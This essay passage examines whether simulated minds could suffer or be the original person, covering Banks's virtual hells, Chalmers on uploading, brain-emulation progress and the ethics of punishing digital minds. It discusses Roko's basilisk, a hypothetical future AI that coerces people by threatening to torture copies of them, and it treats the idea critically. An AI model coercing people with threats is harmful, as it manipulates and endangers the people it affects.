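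Even so, deterrence justifies very little of the torture. If a society condemns 1,000 people a year and never releases them, after a thousand years it is torturing a million people, but the number of living citizens it needs to frighten may not have grown. Visitors can see only a small part of the hell, and what happens to the other inmates makes no difference to them. The people who run the hell could move those inmates somewhere peaceful, as the demon did with Chay for a while, without telling anyone outside. That would answer a defender's objection that letting old inmates go would expose the threat of eternal torment as a lie.

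Perhaps people can be good without the threat. Examined Worlds suggests that members of a more morally developed civilisation, such as the Culture, might be good simply because it is the decent thing to do. The Culture can't settle the question, though, because Banks decided how its citizens would behave and gave them everything they could want. He told Roberts that human beings might be too stupid and aggressive ever to live like that, unless they could find and remove the genes for xenophobia, if there are any.

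## Could a simulated person suffer, and would it be you?

A threat to torture a copy of you raises three questions that people often merge. They are whether the copy would feel anything, whether it would be you or someone else with your memories, and whether anyone could make it accurately enough. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Mind Uploading* (2014), separates feeling from identity, because an upload might be fully conscious and still not be the original person. Versions of the basilisk that punish copies of the dead require the answer to all three questions to be yes. Banks's hells depend mainly on whether the copy can feel, because a direct recording of the brain makes the copy accurate, and torturing it can be wrong whether or not it is the original person.

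### Would the copy feel anything?

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of, so a computer with the right organisation could be conscious. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but adds that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

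In his main argument, Chalmers imagines tiny machines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on saying that they are conscious. If they have no experience by the end, they lost it either all at once or gradually. Losing it all at once would mean swapping a single neuron could end their experience. If it faded, they would at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that experience would survive.

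A biological theorist can reply that the person saying "I'm still conscious" is no evidence of consciousness, because chips that reproduce every input and output would make the person say it whether or not it was true. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument also assumes a computer can reproduce everything neurons do.

Another common objection is that a simulated brain wouldn't be conscious, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Chalmers answers that a simulated computer really does compute, so the question is whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly argues that a digital brain may lack consciousness if consciousness depends on chemistry or electromagnetic fields, but that calling the brain a simulation doesn't show that it lacks consciousness. The objection works only for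 someone who already favours a biological theory of consciousness.

Biological theories have gained support recently. According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), scientists broadly agree that current AI systems are not conscious, and machines that pass for human in conversation without being conscious have weakened confidence in functionalism. Such machines are weaker evidence about copied brains, because a chatbot reproduces what people say, while a copied brain would also reproduce the processes that made them say it. A functionalist can therefore consistently hold that the copy is conscious and the chatbot is not. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, who thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience. The experts' median estimate of the probability that some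 computer system could have experiences was 90%, although the sample probably included too many people who already took the idea seriously.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a conscious system whose experiences never felt bad would not suffer. The inmates of a virtual hell could still suffer, because a faithful copy of a person would include the capacity for pain, and whoever built the hell would want to keep that capacity.

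Some philosophers think that a being without feelings could still have moral claims. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several, including Ladak, who argued in 2024 that sufficiently complex preferences and goals may be enough. If so, locking up a mind-state for ever against its will could wrong it even if it felt nothing. But most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that a computer system without experience could have welfare that could be harmed.

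### Would the copy be you?

Suppose a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him and then runs the copy. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. Most people would say BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a newcomer, so BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original brain is alive, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave. An exact twin raises the same doubt, because you would not feel it if someone hurt your twin, however alike you were.

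Psychological theories of identity support the view that a copy would be the same person, because they hold that a person survives through continuing memories and other mental states, connected in the right way. Gradual replacement lends these theories some support. If surgeons replaced 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months, his brain would end up entirely artificial, yet nobody could name the month in which he died. But Dave stays alive throughout, and an AI that rebuilds someone centuries after their death can't provide that continuity.

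On a compromise view, Dave survives as whoever most closely continues him. If a reader of Roko's post has died, no living person continues them more closely than a replica would, so the replica might be them. But if the AI made two equally good replicas, neither would be the closest, and it seems odd that making a second could stop the first from being you. Chalmers has no settled view and would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to upload him.

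Asking the copy whether it is the same person wouldn't help. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, quotes a respondent as saying that a faithful emulation of someone keen on surviving this way would still be keen on it. By the same reasoning, a faithful copy of Wisse, who said a copy would not be him, would presumably still believe that.

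*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* describes a conflict that also applies to the basilisk. If being you consists only of having a certain psychological pattern, an AI could bring you back by recreating that pattern. But the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that on this view your own survival doesn't matter in the way people assume. It matters in that way only if identity is some further fact beyond the pattern, and then copying the pattern may not bring you back. So a reader who fears the basilisk for selfish reasons seems to need the first view to believe the copy would be them, and the second to justify caring about its survival as their own. They could reject Parfit's argument, and many people would probably dread the torture of someone with all their memories whatever theory they held.

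If the copy feels pain but isn't you, the basilisk's threat gives a purely self-interested reader no reason to obey. A kinder reader might still give in to spare the copy, as people do when someone takes a stranger hostage.

In Banks's hells, the torture is wrong whether or not the simulated victim is the original person. After Prin escapes, technicians restore Chay from an earlier recording, so there are two Chays with a shared past. The one in hell is in agony, whichever of them is the original. Identity is a bigger problem for the hells' defenders than for their opponents, who don't need any theory of it. Anyone who says that the condemned deserve their punishment must believe that a mind-state is the person who did wrong, because otherwise the hell tortures someone who has done nothing. Living people who care only about themselves must believe it too, or the threat of hell won't deter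 them.

### Rebuilding someone from records

Chalmers calls building a mind from surviving records "reconstructive uploading". This is difficult because the records contain so little. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it would probably make something up if you asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

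A diary holds far too little information to determine the exact state of its writer's brain, and many different brain states could have produced the same pages. A superintelligent AI could narrow the possibilities with DNA, photographs and other people's recollections, but it couldn't recover a private thought that left no trace.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of people's personalities, conjectures that a person's knowledge and manner of speaking are easier to copy than the fact that things have been at stake for them. A replica might therefore convince all your friends and still lack something that made you who you were.

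An AI that filled gaps in its knowledge of you with guesses might create a conscious stranger with your name and opinions. You wouldn't feel the stranger's suffering, but it would be just as bad as an exact copy's.

In a passage reproduced on the web page *quotes uploading*, Chalmers doubts that our successors will want to rebuild everyone who left records. To improve his own chances, he considers leaving money in an interest-bearing account to pay them to rebuild him. The LessWrong users who wanted to erase the evidence of their lives were instead trying to avoid being rebuilt.

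### The Simming Problem

Banks returned to simulated people in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). Advanced civilisations in the novel test their plans in simulations before carrying them out. Equations can usually forecast how a crowd or a government will react, but sometimes the forecasters have to model every individual in detail. A model that reacts just as a person would may have to hope and suffer as well. The narrator sums up this "Simming Problem" as "How true to life was it morally justified to be?" Switching off the simulation would also kill the models if they are people.

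A few civilisations in the book breed whole worlds of such people and delete them afterwards, sometimes for fun. Others think deletion is harmless if it is instant and without warning, because nobody has time to suffer. Most either avoid creating these populations or plan to keep them running indefinitely. Even a character who takes the problem seriously acts inconsistently. Nexon notes that a Mind called Caconym uses a simulation to argue that the least significant simulated life matters, and later shuts that simulation down.

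An AI that has to predict people, as Roko's might, could face the same problem. A crude model may be enough to predict someone's shopping, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect models that only match outputs to fail in unfamiliar situations. A threat from a future AI would be very unfamiliar, so the AI might need something close to an emulation to learn whether the threat would work. If it tried 1,000 possible punishments, each on a new copy of the same donor, it might create and kill 1,000 people to influence one. A benevolent AI would have to weigh that harm when deciding whether to make the threat, even if it never punished the donor.

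Simulations made for prediction also let the basilisk threaten you without settling whether a copy of you would be you. If you can't tell whether you are the original donor or one of the AI's simulations, you have a selfish reason to care what happens to the simulations. But you would first need good reason to think that the AI could simulate people with lives as full as yours, in most cases without having scanned their brains.

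Nexon also quotes the novel's Argument of Increasing Decency, according to which cruelty goes with stupidity, so anyone clever enough to simulate a convincing world should be kind. The narrator then doubts this, because the apparent link between intelligence and kindness might be part of the deception. The hells in *Surface Detail* are also evidence against the argument, because the societies that run them are technically advanced.

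### A thousand years in nine hours

A computer could also run a mind much faster than a brain does. In *Enhanced punishment*, a 2013 blog post, the philosopher Rebecca Roache considered what this might mean for prisons. She wrote it on the day an English court sentenced a couple to life in prison, with a minimum of thirty years, for murdering four-year-old Daniel Pelka, whom they had starved and beaten. Roache called even this sentence "almost laughably inadequate". She listed ways technology might make punishment more severe, such as extending prisoners' lives, making time seem to pass more slowly, and uploading their minds.

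A thousand years is 8,766,000 hours. If a computer ran the prisoner's mind a million times faster than a brain, the thousand-year sentence would take about eight hours and 46 minutes. Roache gives eight and a half hours, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. At that speed, a hell that ran for a century would put its inmates through 100 million years. Banks's hell runs more slowly, since Chay's decades in the convent take weeks outside, which suggests a speed-up in the hundreds.

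Newspapers reported that Roache wanted to torture prisoners. She replied in *The future of punishment* in March 2014 that she endorsed none of these methods and was doing philosophy. She had not decided how much retribution matters, but thought punishing people because they deserve it might respect them more than using them to deter others. When a reader objected that her first post had sounded like advocacy, she accepted the criticism and said the post was more emotional than her usual writing.

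Roache had raised the identity problem herself in the original post. Scanning a criminal's brain might kill the criminal or copy them, and she seriously doubted that anyone would ever settle the question well enough to use uploading as a punishment. If scanning only makes a copy, the state would spend those nine hours punishing someone who had committed no crime.

A commenter called David raised a more general objection. A state that wants criminals to suffer more could already use whips and racks. If it rejects those as immoral, it has given up the idea that a criminal's suffering must match the victim's, and faster computers don't change that. Roache replied that there might be room for harsher punishments that still fall short of torture. That could justify a longer sentence for some criminals, but it wouldn't justify the bone mill.

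### Punishment and accident

People might also torture simulated minds without meaning to. The sociologist Mark Carrigan's blog post *The millions of instances of (accidental) torture* quotes a passage from Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* about the trial and error that uploading minds would need. Even a small mismatch between what a simulated brain sees and what it hears might feel like seasickness or pain, so engineers might create thousands or millions of suffering minds and switch them off before getting one right. Carrigan compares this prospect to Banks's digital hells, which still haunt him fifteen years after he read *Surface Detail*.

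The comparison is fair for the victims, since pain caused by a programming error may be as bad as pain caused by a demon. But the engineers would be glad to learn that their failed copies had felt nothing, whereas someone who runs a hell because they believe the dead deserve to suffer would be disappointed. The engineers could also stop until they had a way to detect distress, while a better detector would only help a torturer. If the engineers went ahead knowing that millions of minds would probably suffer, it would be too generous to call the suffering an accident. Carrigan asks what a good enough outcome would not excuse if it can excuse this, and the same question applies to the Pavulean politicians and to Roko's AI.

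Some suffering would be deliberate without being a punishment. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, a hypothetical emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe and useful, engineers erase her memories, trick her into thinking she has escaped, and repeatedly make her anxious or afraid until she stops having unwanted thoughts. One stage lasts about ten million years for her and just under two years for the engineers. Nobody thinks Emma deserves this, but the engineers frighten her on purpose, which makes her treatment more like a hell than a failed upload.

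### How close anyone is to a mind-state

Nobody can yet record a human mind. Charles Day's *Computing hell* (Physics Today, 2013) discusses *Surface Detail*. Day judged that storing a map of the brain's connections was already feasible, since the physics laboratory CERN had collected 2 × 10¹⁷ bytes of data, but he thought making the map would be harder. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that detailed images of a whole human brain would take at least two zettabytes (2 × 10²¹ bytes), 10,000 times CERN's total in 2013.

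*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest finished map, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It has just over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

A brain map is not a running mind either. In March 2026, posts about a virtual fly from the company Eon Systems persuaded many people that someone had uploaded an insect. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the brain model only triggered ready-made walking and grooming routines in the virtual body. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, says a model without an individual's memories or the strengths of its neural connections is generic and doesn't count as an upload. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) concedes that learning, hormones and internal states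 such as hunger are largely missing.

Work on human brains is much further from copying a person. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each. One of the main methods, functional MRI, can't pick out individual neurons. The "digital twin" won't be a mind-state of any of the volunteers, whatever it can predict.

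Neuroscientists disagree about whether copying a person from a preserved brain is possible even in principle. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 of them from autumn 2024. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that the structure of a preserved brain contains enough information for an emulation. The median forecast for a human emulation was around 2125. Bradley and Saad point out that AI could speed up the research, so emulations may arrive sooner than the current rate of progress suggests.

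Other kinds of conscious computer may come before simulated people. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a 50% chance that someone will have created a conscious computer by 2050, and thought the first would probably be an AI system trained on data rather than a copied brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still calls digital minds "largely hypothetical". If they arrive, the respondents expected the public to underestimate how much they can suffer or flourish, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* warns that people might then delete, retrain or punish them without any legal limit.
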